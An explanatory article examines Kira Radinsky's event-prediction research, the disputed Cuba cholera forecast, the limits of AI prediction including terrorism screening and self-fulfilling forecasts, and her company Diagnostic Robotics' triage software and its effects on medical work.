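# Kira Radinsky on what AI can predict, how it changes work, and its risks

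## Who is Kira Radinsky, and how does her event-prediction software work?

Kira Radinsky is an Israeli computer scientist and entrepreneur who works on predictive data mining, the search through large records of the past for patterns that help estimate what will happen next. She earned her degrees at the Technion, the Israel Institute of Technology in Haifa, where she presented her doctoral thesis, *Learning to Predict the Future using Web Knowledge and Dynamics*, in October 2012. As a doctoral student she also worked at Microsoft Research with Eric Horvitz, a co-director of its laboratory in Redmond, Washington. Together they built software to forecast epidemics, deaths and riots from old newspaper reports. The software made her well known in 2013, when MIT Technology Review named her to its annual list of 35 innovators under 35.

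By then she was already running the technical side of SalesPredict, which she had co-founded in 2012 to estimate which of a business's prospective customers would buy. eBay bought the company in 2016, for $40 million according to Globes' *Dr. Kira Radinsky* (2016). She stayed at eBay until 2019, eventually as chief scientist in Israel. In 2017 she co-founded Diagnostic Robotics, which makes prediction software for hospitals and clinics, with Technion professor Moshe Shoham and Technion graduate Jonathan Amir, as the American Technion Society's *High-Tech Future* (2020) reports.

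She is now chief technology officer of Diagnostic Robotics and an associate research professor at the Technion. She also works with Alma Labs, a company that teaches schoolchildren about AI, and is an independent non-executive director of Nebius, which sells computing capacity for AI, according to Nebius' *Board of Directors* page.

### From a news archive to a probability

*Mining the Web to Predict Future Events* (Radinsky and Horvitz, 2013) describes the method behind the forecasts. Radinsky and Horvitz started with the New York Times archive for 1986 to 2007. They then added facts such as a country's economic output, its population density and how much of its area is water, drawn from more than 90 web sources, including Wikipedia.

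The software first groups articles that belong to the same story. It turns each article into a list of words, giving most weight to words that are frequent in that article and rare in the archive, and then finds the 50 articles whose lists are most similar. It links articles into a chain, which Radinsky and Horvitz call a storyline, only if they were published close together. A limit of 14 days worked best, though an older article can still join if a later one mentions its date. Matching on wording alone brings in much unrelated news, so a filter tracks the people, places and organisations named in the chain and stops adding articles once those names become too varied.

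Radinsky and Horvitz checked this step on a separate news collection that people had sorted into stories. The filter raised the share of correctly grouped articles from 34% to 70% but lowered the share of each story's articles that the software found from 80% to 63%. So even with the filter, roughly three in ten articles in a typical storyline did not belong there, and every later step depends on these storylines.

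Specific events are too rare to learn from. "Rwanda cholera outbreak" appeared only 33 times in the archive, and the Comoros, an African island state, never appeared. The software therefore tries broader classes, such as "country in Africa" in place of Rwanda, and keeps them only if they predict better on the training data. It has to broaden the event and the outcome it predicts together. An event somewhere in Africa hardly changes the chance of deaths in Kigali, Rwanda's capital, but it may well change the chance of deaths in the capital of the country where it happened.

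What remains is counting. Each earlier event A has features f₁ to fₙ: the words of the report plus the background facts about the place. For each feature, the software counts how often the later event B follows in the same storyline, and divides by how often the feature occurs at all. It then multiplies the results:

P(B | A) ∝ P(B | f₁) × P(B | f₂) × … × P(B | fₙ)

The multiplication treats the features as independent, which Radinsky and Horvitz call "a naive simplifying assumption". Low income and crowded settlement often occur together, for example, so the formula can count much the same evidence twice.

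### Drought, flood, cholera

Their main example uses three reports from the Times. On 17 February 2006 the paper described a severe drought in eastern Africa. On 26 January 2007 it reported a deadly storm in Angola, and four days later it reported a sharp rise in Angolan cholera cases after floods. When run on this part of the archive, the software issued one alert at the drought and another at the storm. The statement that a warning could have gone out nearly a year ahead is based on the drought alert.

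The learned probabilities show why the choice of class matters. A report of drought led to a report of flood 18% of the time. A flood led to cholera only 1% of the time overall, but 14% of the time in countries where water covers more than 5% of the territory, and 16% where population density was also above 100. For Rwanda alone the figure was 67%, based on very few cases. Simply multiplying the 18% by the 16% gives about a 3% chance that a drought in a wet, crowded country leads to cholera. That may be many times the ordinary risk, and the alerts in this example mark such jumps in probability, but an alert at that point would still be wrong far more often than right.

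The events in the example are also less closely connected than they appear. Angola is on the Atlantic coast, far from the drought in eastern Africa. Radinsky and Horvitz print text about flooding on the Zambezi in Mozambique under the Angolan storm headline. Elsewhere in the paper, they use the same dates for a storyline about Rwanda.

Radinsky and Horvitz's stronger case is Bangladesh. Of 19 significant droughts there between 1960 and 1991, 84%, or 16, had a cholera outbreak later in the storyline. That figure has to be weighed against the base rate, which is how common cholera was there anyway. According to a study they cite, Bangladesh had about 50,000 cholera cases even in the quieter years of the late 1980s. In such a country, a report of cholera will sooner or later follow almost any event, and Radinsky and Horvitz give no matching figure for years without drought. The American Technion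 Society has since made a different and much larger claim, that droughts and then storms came before 84% of cholera cases.

The software linked drought to cholera only for dense populations in poor countries close to water. It therefore assigned no cholera risk to New York City's 1989 drought, which led to nothing worse than water restrictions.

### How well it did in tests

Radinsky and Horvitz held back the decade 1998–2007 for their main tests, which leaves 1986–1997 for training. However, they also write that they estimated probabilities from events up to the start of each test storyline, so the later tests may have drawn on more recent news. They tested predictions of deaths, riots, and outbreaks of cholera, malaria or dysentery. A broader test covered every headline of 2006 and 2007. The software received only the opening article of a storyline, which could not mention the kind of event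 being predicted. They counted the software as predicting an event when it rated that event more likely than not.

Precision and recall measure how well a system predicts events. Precision is the share of its alerts that turn out to be right, and recall is the share of actual events for which it gave an alert. A system can score well on one and badly on the other. For example, a system that gives only one alert in a decade, and is right, has perfect precision but very low recall.

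Radinsky and Horvitz compared their model with two simpler methods. One used only how often an event had appeared in past news, in effect its base rate. The other used words that occur together to estimate whether a reader would think one report implied a later one. They present this second method as an approximation of human judgement, but no people made forecasts in the study. Each cell in the table below gives precision, then recall.

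| Event | Full model | Past frequency | Word co-occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any headline | 24%, 100% | under 1%, 100% | 7%, 100% |
| Deaths | 83%, 81% | 59%, under 1% | 46%, 61% |
| Disease outbreaks | 61%, 33% | 13%, 3% | 40%, under 1% |
| Riots | 91%, 51% | 50%, 1% | 61%, 14% |

The model had higher precision than both alternatives in every category, and higher recall in all three specific categories. The background facts and broader classes also helped. When the model used news text alone, its precision for disease outbreaks was 44%.

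But of the three subjects, the software did worst on disease, the one that made it famous. About four in ten of its outbreak alerts were wrong, and it missed two outbreaks in three. Radinsky and Horvitz's introduction gives a precision of 70% to 90%, but their own result for disease falls below that range. The World (2016), summarising a report by MIT Technology Review, said the software "is right between 70 to 90 percent of the time", and Refinery29 (2013) gave the same range as Radinsky's accuracy. Neither mentioned the missed events.

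"A cholera outbreak warning can be given a year in advance," Radinsky said in The Algemeiner's *Technion, Microsoft Predict World Disease Outbreaks* (2013). But in the tests, the median gap between alert and event for disease outbreaks was 12 days. The average was 273 days because a minority of very early alerts pulled it up.

These percentages also may not hold in live use because of how the test storylines were chosen. By Radinsky and Horvitz's description, they drew those for each category from storylines in which a relevant word, such as "cholera" or "killed", appeared at some later point. Most storylines in a live newsfeed never lead to an epidemic. Suppose, for illustration, that a system catches 33% of outbreaks and raises a false alarm in 5% of storylines without one. If half of 1,000 storylines end in an outbreak, it gives 165 correct alerts and 25 false ones, a precision of 87%.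 If only ten do, it gives about three correct alerts and 50 false ones, a precision of 6%. At the same detection and false-alarm rates, precision falls as outbreaks become rarer, but the paper contains no trial on a live feed that would show how large the drop is.

### Regularities and causes

The software finds regularities in what a newspaper reported. Radinsky and Horvitz are fairly careful about this. They call storylines a heuristic for identifying possible causal relationships, and they treat the order of reports as an approximation to the order of events. The software misses any outbreak that the Times did not report. Counting how often one event follows another also cannot show whether drought helps to bring on cholera, or whether poor countries with bad water supplies simply suffer more from both. Settling that requires a comparison with similar places that had no drought, or evidence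 of the mechanism. For floods, Radinsky and Horvitz cite an outside study of Bangladesh that found between 300,000 and a million cholera cases in the flood years 1987 and 1988. They offer much less outside evidence for drought.

An alerting service may not need to know whether a warning sign causes the event, because a reliable sign is useful either way. Causation matters more when someone wants to use the pattern to prevent the outcome, or to apply it in a place unlike those in the archive. In a 2013 interview with The Jerusalem Post, Radinsky modestly described her work as an analysis of the probabilities of future outcomes and "not about predicting the future".

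People could have made some of the paper's example predictions without a news archive. One riot alert came on the day in February 2000 when a jury acquitted four New York police officers of killing Amadou Diallo, an unarmed man, and marchers protested the next day. Many New Yorkers could have made the same forecast. Radinsky and Horvitz could reply that experts make few such inferences, often after the fact, whereas software can monitor every country all the time. This argument for broader coverage seems reasonable, provided that the false alarms stay manageable.

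### What did she forecast for Cuba?

The best-known story about Radinsky is that her software predicted Cuba's first cholera outbreak in 130 years. The 2013 paper cannot support this story because it never mentions Cuba and its news archive ends years before the outbreak. The Times of Israel's *Israeli 'web prophet' maps the past to predict the future* still credits the forecast to "their paper".

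Cuba's health ministry confirmed the cholera outbreak in the city of Manzanillo on 3 July 2012, with 53 cases and three deaths, after weeks of heavy rain and high temperatures, according to the *Epidemiological update* of the ECDC, the European Union's disease-control agency. By the end of August the government had declared the outbreak over, with 417 cases, according to fitfortravel's *Cholera in Cuba (Update)* (2012).

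Sources disagree on how far ahead the software predicted the outbreak. The citation for Radinsky's 2013 award, reprinted in the Technion's *MIT top 35 Innovator*, gives "months earlier", NoCamels (2013) gives several months, and IEEE Spectrum's *Profile* (2015) gives a few weeks. The citation also credits the software with reading 150 years of news, but that figure applies to Pundit, an earlier system that learned from headlines stating that one thing caused another. In *Learning to Predict from Textual Data*, Radinsky et al. (2012) found that Pundit performed as well as non-expert humans.

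Radinsky gave her most detailed account of the cholera alert to the American Technion Society in 2020. She said the system picked up an article about a drought in Cuba in April 2011 and "a year and a half later" identified tropical storms, the second step of the pattern. She alerted relief organisations, and cholera soon followed. But a year and a half after April 2011 is October 2012, three months after the outbreak began. The Times of Israel's version has the same problem, because it ends the rainy season with Hurricane Sandy, which also struck that October. Perhaps she recalled the interval loosely and the trigger was the heavy rain of early summer, in which case an alert a few weeks before the outbreak would fit. The pattern itself may also have changed, since Refinery29 quotes her describing a storm two years after a drought, while the award citation describes floods about a year after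 one.

Radinsky told ISRAEL21c in early 2013 that the software had used Wikipedia data about countries with similar statistics, because the New York Times had not reported the events that led up to the Cuban outbreak. That is hard to reconcile with the software having used an article about a Cuban drought, unless the article came from another source.

None of these accounts gives the date of the alert, the probability attached to it or the name of an organisation that received it. Radinsky and Horvitz produced the Angolan and Bangladeshi alerts retrospectively, by running the software on old news, and said so. The Cuban alert may have been a real forecast, since Radinsky has consistently said it came beforehand, but without a dated record this remains her claim.

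Even a genuine alert would have been less surprising than "first in 130 years" suggests, because cholera was already in the region. The Pan American Health Organization's *Epidemiological Alerts and Updates 2012* includes a cholera alert issued in anticipation of the rainy season on 4 May 2012, two months before the Cuban announcement. PAHO (2012) also recorded rising case numbers in the Dominican Republic from that April. Drought and flood can spread an infection once it has arrived, but somebody or something has to bring it, and health officials did not know how it reached Cuba.

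## What does she say AI can predict about events and people?

Radinsky made her broadest claim about prediction in a Psychology Today interview quoted by Technion Canada. She said AI can predict "things that have a pattern". She called it a philosophical question whether anything is random, since an event that seems random may be "part of a pattern that we don't have data for". She concluded that, for anyone who believes everything has a pattern, AI can predict the future, and "We just need more data for that."

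This combines two claims, both of which have problems. The first is that AI can predict everything if nothing is random. The second is that, in practice, only a shortage of data prevents it from doing so.

Lotteries show what is wrong with the conditional claim. STATtr@k (2026), a magazine of the American Statistical Association, uses them to mark the limit of what AI can do, because language, images and human behaviour contain patterns while lottery draws contain only noise. Radinsky could reply that lottery balls obey the laws of mechanics, so a draw is unmeasured rather than random. That may be right, but the pattern would then lie in the position and speed of every ball just before the draw. Past winning numbers don't include that information, so even a million more of them would not help AI predict the next draw.

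Even with the right measurements, a forecaster may not be able to predict far ahead, because small errors grow in many systems. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every two days. Ten doublings multiply it by about a thousand, so measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only 20 days. Even a world without chance could therefore be unpredictable a few months ahead. Radinsky did say "if", and she presented her claim as philosophy rather than as a finding.

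### Is more data all that is missing?

Some data can never be recovered, such as what a group of officers said to each other before a coup if nobody recorded it.

Rare events are harder to predict, as Radinsky found with cholera. In a podcast interview quoted in Gradient Flow's *Forecasting events, from disease outbreaks to sales to cancer research*, she said the pattern of drought, then storms, then cholera at first rested on "around six examples from Angola", which she conceded was not a lot. Six is very few for software that searches through many possible patterns. Suppose it checks 1,000 useless warning signs, each present half the time by chance. About 16 of them would have been present before all six outbreaks. Only data from more outbreaks can rule those signs out, and researchers can't create outbreaks to get it.

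She looked to Bangladesh for more cases. In the podcast, she reversed the 2013 paper's figure, much as the American Technion Society did, and said that 84% of cholera outbreaks followed a drought. That percentage doesn't measure how likely an outbreak is once a drought begins.

People also react to forecasts. On 4 April 2020 Diagnostic Robotics predicted that COVID-19 was rising in three Israeli towns, Migdal HaEmek, Tiberias and Ashkelon. The government confirmed this and imposed a lockdown two days later, according to Technion Canada's *An Oracle for the Digital Age*. If the lockdown worked, a correct warning would look like a false alarm in the later case counts. More data about the past does not solve this, because the warning changed what happened next. Radinsky told MIT Technology Review that her passion was to help humanity anticipate "and ultimately affect" future outcomes.

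She was more guarded when the economist Shlomo Maital interviewed her for The Jerusalem Report. Maital (2013), in *Predicting the future*, asked her about Black Swans, the writer Nassim Taleb's term for high-impact events that surprise everyone. She answered that "some Black Swans may be whiter than they appear" but that she did not claim to be able to predict every event. Maital also asked whether past relationships can mislead when the odds are unknown and keep changing. She replied that probabilities always change, but some patterns remain "if we abstract them correctly". That condition is important because a forecaster often can't tell whether an abstraction was correct until the next event confirms or contradicts it.

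### From buyers to a world war

Radinsky's most concrete claims about predicting people concern business customers. In the podcast she described a company with a list of 20,000 names, gathered from business cards and website registrations, and only five salespeople to call them. SalesPredict's software picked out the likely buyers, estimated the size of each deal, and predicted which existing customers were about to leave. It also had to explain its predictions in ordinary language. "Nobody likes black boxes," she said. She applied the same rule to predictions about news events, because without a reason the user has nothing to act on.

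Sales are well suited to this kind of prediction because a company has many past sales to learn from, usually finds out the outcome fairly soon, and loses only a phone call when a guess is wrong. The software does not have to be right about any particular person, as long as it ranks potential customers better than the salespeople would.

The company claimed to raise conversions by 25% while filtering out 50% of bad leads, according to the Israeli Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Bold scientist, brilliant black-belt* (2014). In a hypothetical list of 20,000 people, 400 of whom would buy, removing half of the other 19,600 would leave 400 buyers among 10,200 names. The share of buyers would rise from 2% to 3.9%, which is nearly double and far more than a 25% increase. The claimed gain may be smaller because the filter also removed some real buyers, or because salespeople were already good at skipping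 hopeless names.

Radinsky told Maital that her algorithms were general purpose and could predict many kinds of events "given the right data". She later used the same algorithms in work with doctors on predicting cancer. When Maital asked whether there were "far more world-changing applications" for her talent than sales, she called it a fair question, described SalesPredict as a crucial step towards such applications, and said she would love to answer again in five years. Four years later she co-founded Diagnostic Robotics.

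She said her early software made only trivial forecasts about political events. It had learned from known causes and effects, so after the killing of an Iranian professor it predicted a funeral. She and her colleagues then added correlations that nobody had identified as causal, hoping to find something less obvious. In 2015 she told IEEE Spectrum that the system also used web searches. When searches on a topic jumped, it looked for earlier jumps in the same topic and checked what was happening in those places at the time.

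IEEE Spectrum credits the system with predicting early riots of the Arab Spring, the wave of uprisings that began in Tunisia in late 2010. Maital says the forecast was based on a link between dictators, a sharp rise in the price of bread, and unrest. Neither source gives the forecast's date or probability. Bread prices have also risen sharply in many places without an uprising, so readers would need to know how often such alerts were wrong to judge the system.

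In August 2021 she discussed prediction on a podcast from Kan, Israel's public broadcaster. The Technion (2021) announced the episode by asking whether it is possible to predict epidemics, coups or genocide. This was the university's question, so it is not evidence that she claimed she could predict coups.

Her clearest statement of a limit on what AI can predict came in March 2022, just after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, in Calcalist's *The empathy and pain we feel is for fear of it spreading* (2022). The interviewer asked whether the world was heading for a third world war. She described a scenario in which the fighting reached Finland, Norway expected to be next, NATO had to attack, and the United States and Britain joined in. But she gave no probability for it, because "there are not enough historical events to build patterns for World War III." There have been only two world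 wars, so collecting more data would not solve this problem.

When the interviewer pointed out that she had not predicted the invasion, Radinsky answered that half the world had, and that the hard part is anticipating the long term. But she also said of the tanks heading for Kyiv, "I did not think it would come to this." Both statements can be true if some further conflict was easy to predict but its scale was not. She also said that a country in economic decline "is always kicking", and gave Germany as her other example. Two countries are too few to support "always", and testing the idea would require counting the declining countries that did not go to war.

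By then, she told Calcalist, she was making pattern-based predictions only in health.

### Can AI pick out a terrorist in advance?

Several outlets have linked Radinsky to predicting terrorism, mostly in their own words. When Maital asked her in 2013 about the Israel Defense Prize she had won at 19, she said she could not comment, except that she had worked with extremely talented people. In February 2021 Israel's Channel 13 introduced her as someone who had helped the defence establishment thwart terrorist attacks, according to the Technion's *CS Graduate and Faculty Kira Radinsky is Considered One of the Brightest* (2021). In September 2026 the newsletter This Week in IsraelTech promoted a podcast episode with her under the titles "Israel Uses AI To Predict Terrorists" and "Israeli AI Predicting Terror & Death".

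The broadcaster and the hosts chose those words, so they are not evidence of Radinsky's views on how accurately AI can identify an attacker or whether a state should use it for that. The limits she described in 2013 and 2022 concern the availability of past examples and how far ahead the forecast is. Neither interviewer asked her whether it is right to act against a person because of a prediction.

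Predicting attackers is much harder than predicting buyers because attackers are so rare. In an invented example, a population of 1,000,000 people includes 10 future attackers, and a test flags 99% of the attackers but also wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Cleared |
|---|---|---|
| 10 attackers | about 10 | about 0 |
| 999,990 others | about 10,000 | about 990,000 |

The test finds nearly every attacker, so its recall is excellent. Its precision is about 0.1%, meaning that only one flagged person in a thousand is an attacker. If false alarms fell a hundredfold, to one in 10,000 innocent people, the test would still flag about 100 innocent people along with the 10 attackers. It would also be very hard to show that a real test was this good, because with only 10 attackers to check it against, a single miss lowers the measured detection rate by ten percentage points.

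A list like this could still be useful, since it narrows a million people to about ten thousand. The harm from a mistake depends on what happens to the people on the list. A salesperson who calls the wrong person wastes a few minutes, but a security service that arrests the wrong person does serious harm.

Israel has used a system of this kind. *Do Algorithms Dream Up Electric Terrorists?*, Nery Ramati's 2025 doctoral thesis at Dublin City University, examines a tool that the Israeli Security Agency (Shin Bet) used in the occupied Palestinian territories from 2015 to 2017. The agency wanted to identify individual attackers before they struck, during a wave of attacks that began in October 2015. Ramati is a lawyer who defended Palestinians in Israel's military courts, so he came to the subject as an opponent of the prosecution. He drew on interviews, public sources, freedom of information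 requests and long legal proceedings. Channel 13's remark about Radinsky is not evidence that she had any part in the agency's tool.

Ramati traces his research to a hearing near Ramallah on 25 February 2016. There he met Sohaib, a 19-year-old whom the authorities had arrested at home in the middle of the night five days earlier. Sohaib said the police had questioned him once, asking whether he was planning an attack, which he denied, and showing him his own Facebook page. They had not confronted him with anyone else's testimony.

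To study the people the tool had identified, Ramati analysed indictments for incitement based on Facebook posts. He also describes a later shift to administrative arrests, which require no trial. An indictment for a post does not show that its author would have attacked anyone. A conviction adds little evidence, because by Ramati's account these courts convict in 99.7% of cases, so almost any group of defendants would have produced nearly the same result, however they were chosen.

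Ramati also argues that such tools must continuously analyse both public and private surveillance data to be effective. For predictions about individuals, "more data" therefore means watching a whole population, nearly all of whom will never attack anyone. He suggests ways to make these tools more efficient and less harmful, but he questions whether they are necessary even under the best conditions. He thinks they appeal partly because they relieve officials of some moral responsibility by handing difficult decisions to an algorithm. This claim about motives is harder to establish than an error rate, but it would help explain why an agency might want a tool whose accuracy is in doubt.

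### Predictions that make themselves come true

Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, raises a different objection in *Prophecy* (2026), a podcast conversation with her colleague Caroline Green about Véliz's book of the same name. Véliz is criticising predictive AI in general, not replying to Radinsky. She argues that a prediction about a person can cause the outcome it predicts.

Her main example is hiring. An algorithm rates an applicant as unemployable. Other companies use much the same algorithm, or one trained on much the same data, so they reject the applicant too. The applicant finds no job, and the developer can cite this as proof that the algorithm is accurate. People with unusual careers are especially at risk of this because they do not resemble past successful candidates. Véliz also recalls a hiring algorithm at Amazon that marked down CVs for mentioning things like a women's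 soccer team, because most of the company's successful candidates in the previous ten years had been men.

The same thing can happen in sales. If software gives a lead a low score, nobody calls, the person does not buy, and the score looks correct. In counter-terrorism, an agency can count every arrested person who never attacks as an attack prevented. A business can check the software's predictions fairly simply by ignoring them for a random sample, calling some low-scoring leads or hiring some low-scoring applicants, and seeing what happens. To run the same check, a security service would have to leave alone some of the people it considers most dangerous, which it is unlikely to do.

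Véliz goes further and says that the future is unknowable. That seems too strong, because a forecast doesn't affect whether a drought happens, and people can check the forecast against the outcome. Her argument is strongest when someone with power over a person acts on a prediction about them. In an interview with Lawfare, she added that when we ask prophets what to do because we are afraid, we are "giving away our power".

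### How well does AI forecast in late 2026?

For public events, at least, AI forecasts now compare well with human ones. In September 2026, AI systems came first and second in the Metaculus Cup, a contest for people and machines on the forecasting site Metaculus. No AI had won it before, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026).

Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) separately compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August 2026. The professionals finished 0.26 points per question ahead, which is a statistical tie. The gap was about as small in the spring, but a year before that it was 20 points.

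These results support Radinsky more strongly than her own 2013 tests, because those included no human forecasters. They also fit her remark that the near future is easier to predict, because a contest needs questions that can be settled in a reasonable time. But a tie with professionals does not show how often either team was right, and a few months of questions cannot show whether AI can foresee a world war decades away. Skill at forecasting public events also does not carry over to picking ten attackers out of a million people.

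## What does she say AI will do to jobs, medicine and education?

Radinsky's fullest statement about AI and work is about doctors. In late November 2022, when she was chief executive of Diagnostic Robotics, she spoke at TechTLV, the annual technology conference of the Israeli newspaper Calcalist. Technion's *Kira Radinsky* (2022) reports her forecast that in ten years people would wait six hours in emergency departments instead of three. As a remedy, she described how her company had collected data on more than a hundred million encounters between patients and family doctors, and had built software that interviews patients and works out which tests they need. The family doctor could then concentrate on "relationships and diagnosis".

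If demand for care grows faster than the number of clinicians, patients wait longer or each clinician has to see more of them. Software that takes over some of the work lets each clinician see more people. Radinsky was therefore proposing to automate only parts of a doctor's job.

### Could waits really double?

A doubling is less extreme than it sounds, because waits grow much faster than demand once a department is nearly full. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, there is one doctor, and both arrivals and treatment times vary at random. If u is the share of time that the doctor is busy, then:

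average wait = average treatment time × u / (1 − u)

When the doctor is busy 80% of the time, the average wait is four times as long as the average treatment. If demand rises by 11%, the doctor is busy 89% of the time and the wait doubles. Diverting a tenth of the patients would then halve the wait. A real emergency department has many doctors and also needs beds and scanners, so the figures would differ, but waits there also climb steeply near full capacity.

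In an interview at the same conference, CTech's *Kira Radinsky*, Radinsky said people were waiting 3.6 hours on average and that "it's soon going to be eight hours or more". Going from three hours to six in ten years means growth of about 7% a year. At that rate, a 3.6-hour wait would take more than 11 years to reach eight hours, which doesn't fit her word "soon". She may have been talking about two different countries, but neither report names one. If the average wait rose steadily from three hours to six, it would be about four hours by the end of 2026. Nobody can check whether her forecast is on course without knowing the country and how she measured waiting time.

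She blamed much of the problem on unnecessary visits, saying in *Being an entrepreneur is like jumping off a cliff*, a December 2022 CTech profile, that 70% of people in American emergency rooms should not have come. She gave no source for the figure, and it depends heavily on when someone judges whether a visit was necessary. A person with chest pain may turn out to have heartburn, but neither the patient nor anyone using the software knows that on arrival. Diverting minor cases also helps less if the main bottleneck is a shortage of hospital beds, because people with minor complaints rarely need one.

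### How do the software and the clinician divide the work?

Diagnostic Robotics began with triage, sorting patients by how urgently they need care and where they should get it. In 2019 CTech described its products as robots that assess how urgent each case is while patients wait for a doctor. In a Maariv interview summarised by the Technion (2021), Radinsky called patients' initial screening the key to relieving the burden on the health system.

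Radinsky says the software first interviews the patient, then predicts where the patient should go. It can also identify the tests a doctor will need. The doctor comes in at the end, when the patient's answers and perhaps the test results are already available. The company also works with nurse call centres to match each caller with the right kind of care.

The difficulty is deciding how cautious the software should be. Suppose 1,000 people are about to go to an emergency department and 50 of them need to. Software that sends 96% of the urgent cases and 30% of the others to hospital would reduce arrivals from 1,000 to 333. It would also miss two of the urgent cases, and a nurse checking its decisions would have to find them among the 667 people it sent elsewhere. More cautious software might catch them, but it would send more people to hospital.

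The company's second kind of software is meant to identify patients before they ask for help. Radinsky told CTech that the company had gained access to 60 billion claims (the bills that clinics and hospitals send to insurers) and to records of doctors' meetings with patients. It used these to build a system to detect people whose health was deteriorating and to suggest what could stop the decline. A clinician or care team would have to act on the suggestion. In Technion's *How to combine scientific experiments with algorithmics and intelligence Artificial* (2023), she said the company uses medical files to identify when to make "a pro-active appointment".

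Insurance claims are an incomplete record of illness. Someone who is seriously ill but rarely sees a doctor generates few claims, so software trained on them may rate that person as low risk.

Radinsky said the system tries to find "patients we can save", who are not necessarily those at highest risk. Suppose a nurse's call lowers one group's chance of going into hospital from 60% to 58%, and another group's from 20% to 10%. Calling 100 people in the first group would prevent two admissions, while calling 100 in the second would prevent ten. She made a similar point about her earlier work on riots, saying it is much better to predict "something you can actually do something about".

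But old records alone are a poor guide to who would benefit. They show what happened to patients under the care they received, and doctors usually give extra care to people who already seem worse. Radinsky and Horvitz faced the same problem with drought and cholera, where a pattern in the archive did not establish a cause. The most reliable solution is to offer the calls to a random half of the flagged patients and compare the two halves.

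### Does it work?

In *ValiantCEO Magazine* (2023), Diagnostic Robotics describes itself as a leading provider that uses billions of medical records to match patients with "personalized care journeys", which it says reduce the burden on health systems and improve outcomes. The company sells the product and cites no trial or figures there to support these claims.

The American Technion Society reported during the COVID-19 pandemic that all four of Israel's health maintenance organisations, which provide the population's basic care, used the system. So did Israel's emergency services, the US state of Rhode Island and the Indian state of Odisha. This was wide adoption for a company founded in 2017. It suggests that health officials found the software useful, or at least worth trying in an emergency, but it does not show that patients waited less or stayed healthier.

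Comparing patients before and after they join such a programme could easily mislead. Software that looks for deteriorating patients tends to pick people during a bad year, and some of them will recover without help. Suppose the selected patients averaged two hospital visits in the year before they joined. If they would have averaged 1.5 the next year anyway, the company could report a 25% fall in visits that its software did not cause. A randomised trial avoids this error because the patients who get no call recover at the same natural rate.

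Even if the software does save time, Radinsky's two aims for that time conflict. A family doctor who sees 24 patients a day for 15 minutes each would gain two hours if the software saved five minutes per visit. The clinic could use those hours to see 12 more patients for ten minutes each, which would shorten the queue, or it could keep visits at 15 minutes and give every patient five more minutes of conversation. It could also do some of each, but not both in full. If demand grows as fast as she expects, managers will be under pressure to choose the extra patients, and doctors may end up making more diagnoses per day with no more time for relationships with patients.

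### Is diagnosis still the doctor's part?

The distinction Radinsky drew in 2022 was already unclear, because choosing tests is part of making a diagnosis. A doctor orders a scan for a blood clot after deciding that a clot is a serious possibility. If software chooses the tests and omits the scan, the doctor may never see the evidence of a clot. The doctor therefore has to check the software's choice of tests as well as interpret the results, which takes up some of the time saved.

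AI has since gone further in radiology, the specialty that interprets medical images, than in the rest of medicine. Smithsonian magazine's *How A.I. Will Reshape Radiology* reports that by early 2026 about three-quarters of the 1,400 AI-enabled medical devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration were for radiology. Some of these devices do the kind of work that Radinsky wanted to automate, such as drafting reports or moving urgent images to the front of the queue. Others find abnormalities and perform as well as or better than human physicians.

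The evidence so far supports her on jobs. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, predicted that computers would replace radiologists within five years. Ten years later, AI has taken on a central task of the profession, but the number of radiologists has kept growing. Forecasters expect it to rise by at least 26% over the next three decades. That is only about 0.8% a year, and a forecast that long could easily be wrong given how fast AI is improving.

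The evidence on diagnosis is less favourable to her, because AI can now do much of the part she wanted to leave to doctors, at least for images. The usual reason for keeping a radiologist involved is that people and software make different mistakes. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford University, gives a hypothetical example in which software detects 95% of the nodules in chest scans and radiologists detect 90%. Out of 1,000 nodules, the software misses 50. If the radiologist's mistakes are unrelated to the software's, the radiologist will find 45 of those 50, for a combined total of 995. If the same nodules are hard for both, the radiologist may add nothing.

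The gain also disappears if the radiologist overrules the software too often. Rejecting 5% of its 950 correct findings would lose about 48 nodules, slightly more than the 45 gained. Nina Kottler, chief medical AI officer at Mosaic Clinical Technologies, therefore asks how to ensure that radiologists accept the software's answer whenever it is right and reject it whenever it is wrong.

Trusting AI too much is just as dangerous. Smithsonian magazine describes a study in which even experienced radiologists became much less accurate at reading mammograms when they saw incorrect AI predictions. Kottler suggests tracking how often each radiologist agrees with the software. A radiologist who accepts 99 of 100 results from a tool that is 95% accurate has let through at least four errors. She also wants radiologists to learn when a tool is likely to fail, such as when the patient moved in the scanner.

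Well-designed combinations of doctors and AI can still help patients. In an analysis of 43 clinical trials, AI-assisted colonoscopies revealed more polyps than conventional ones. In a Swedish study published in 2026, patients whose mammogram screening used AI had fewer cancers diagnosed between screenings, which are often cancers that the previous screening missed. Neither benefit requires the doctor to diagnose alone while the software handles the preliminaries.

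Radinsky could object that she was talking about family doctors. A radiologist works mainly from images, whereas a family doctor has to interpret vague complaints from someone who may be frightened or leave out something important. The distinction is fair, and success with scans does not prove that AI can manage a whole consultation. But her own software interviews patients, so it is already meant to handle some of those vague complaints. By 2026, relationships seem to be the more secure part of her division, with diagnosis becoming a task that doctors and software share.

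That would change the skills doctors need. In a 2026 survey by the American Medical Association, more than a quarter of physicians said they had received no training about AI, and only 11% said they had received a lot.

### What does she say about skills and schooling?

Radinsky does not appear to have publicly predicted how AI will affect jobs outside medicine, such as programming or entry-level office work. Her SalesPredict software did divide work in a similar way, choosing which customers to call and leaving the calls to salespeople.

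There is also little record of her views on education. Technion's *The Reignite Interview Series Hosts Kira Radinsky* (2025) reports that she discussed the future of education on the podcast *It's Time for Education*, but gives none of her conclusions. IsraelTech promoted its September 2026 episode with her for its discussion of terrorism and death, not education.

Radinsky comes closest to giving advice on skills when she describes her move into medicine. She told CTech that she had known nothing about health care until she began working with Professor Varda Shalev, which is "where I started to understand the language". She added that making an impact in health care requires building things as well as studying them. This suggests that she values knowledge of the field where AI will be used as well as technical skill, though she was describing her own unusual career and did not present it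 as a plan for schools.

Radinsky works with Alma Labs, an education company. According to Startupim's *Alma Labs* (2026), the company started in February 2026 and is building a platform to teach middle-school students "the language of artificial intelligence" through games, challenges and group projects, with support for teachers. It had five employees and no outside funding when Startupim last updated its entry in July. Startupim does not list Radinsky among the founders, so the company's approach is only indirect evidence of what she believes.

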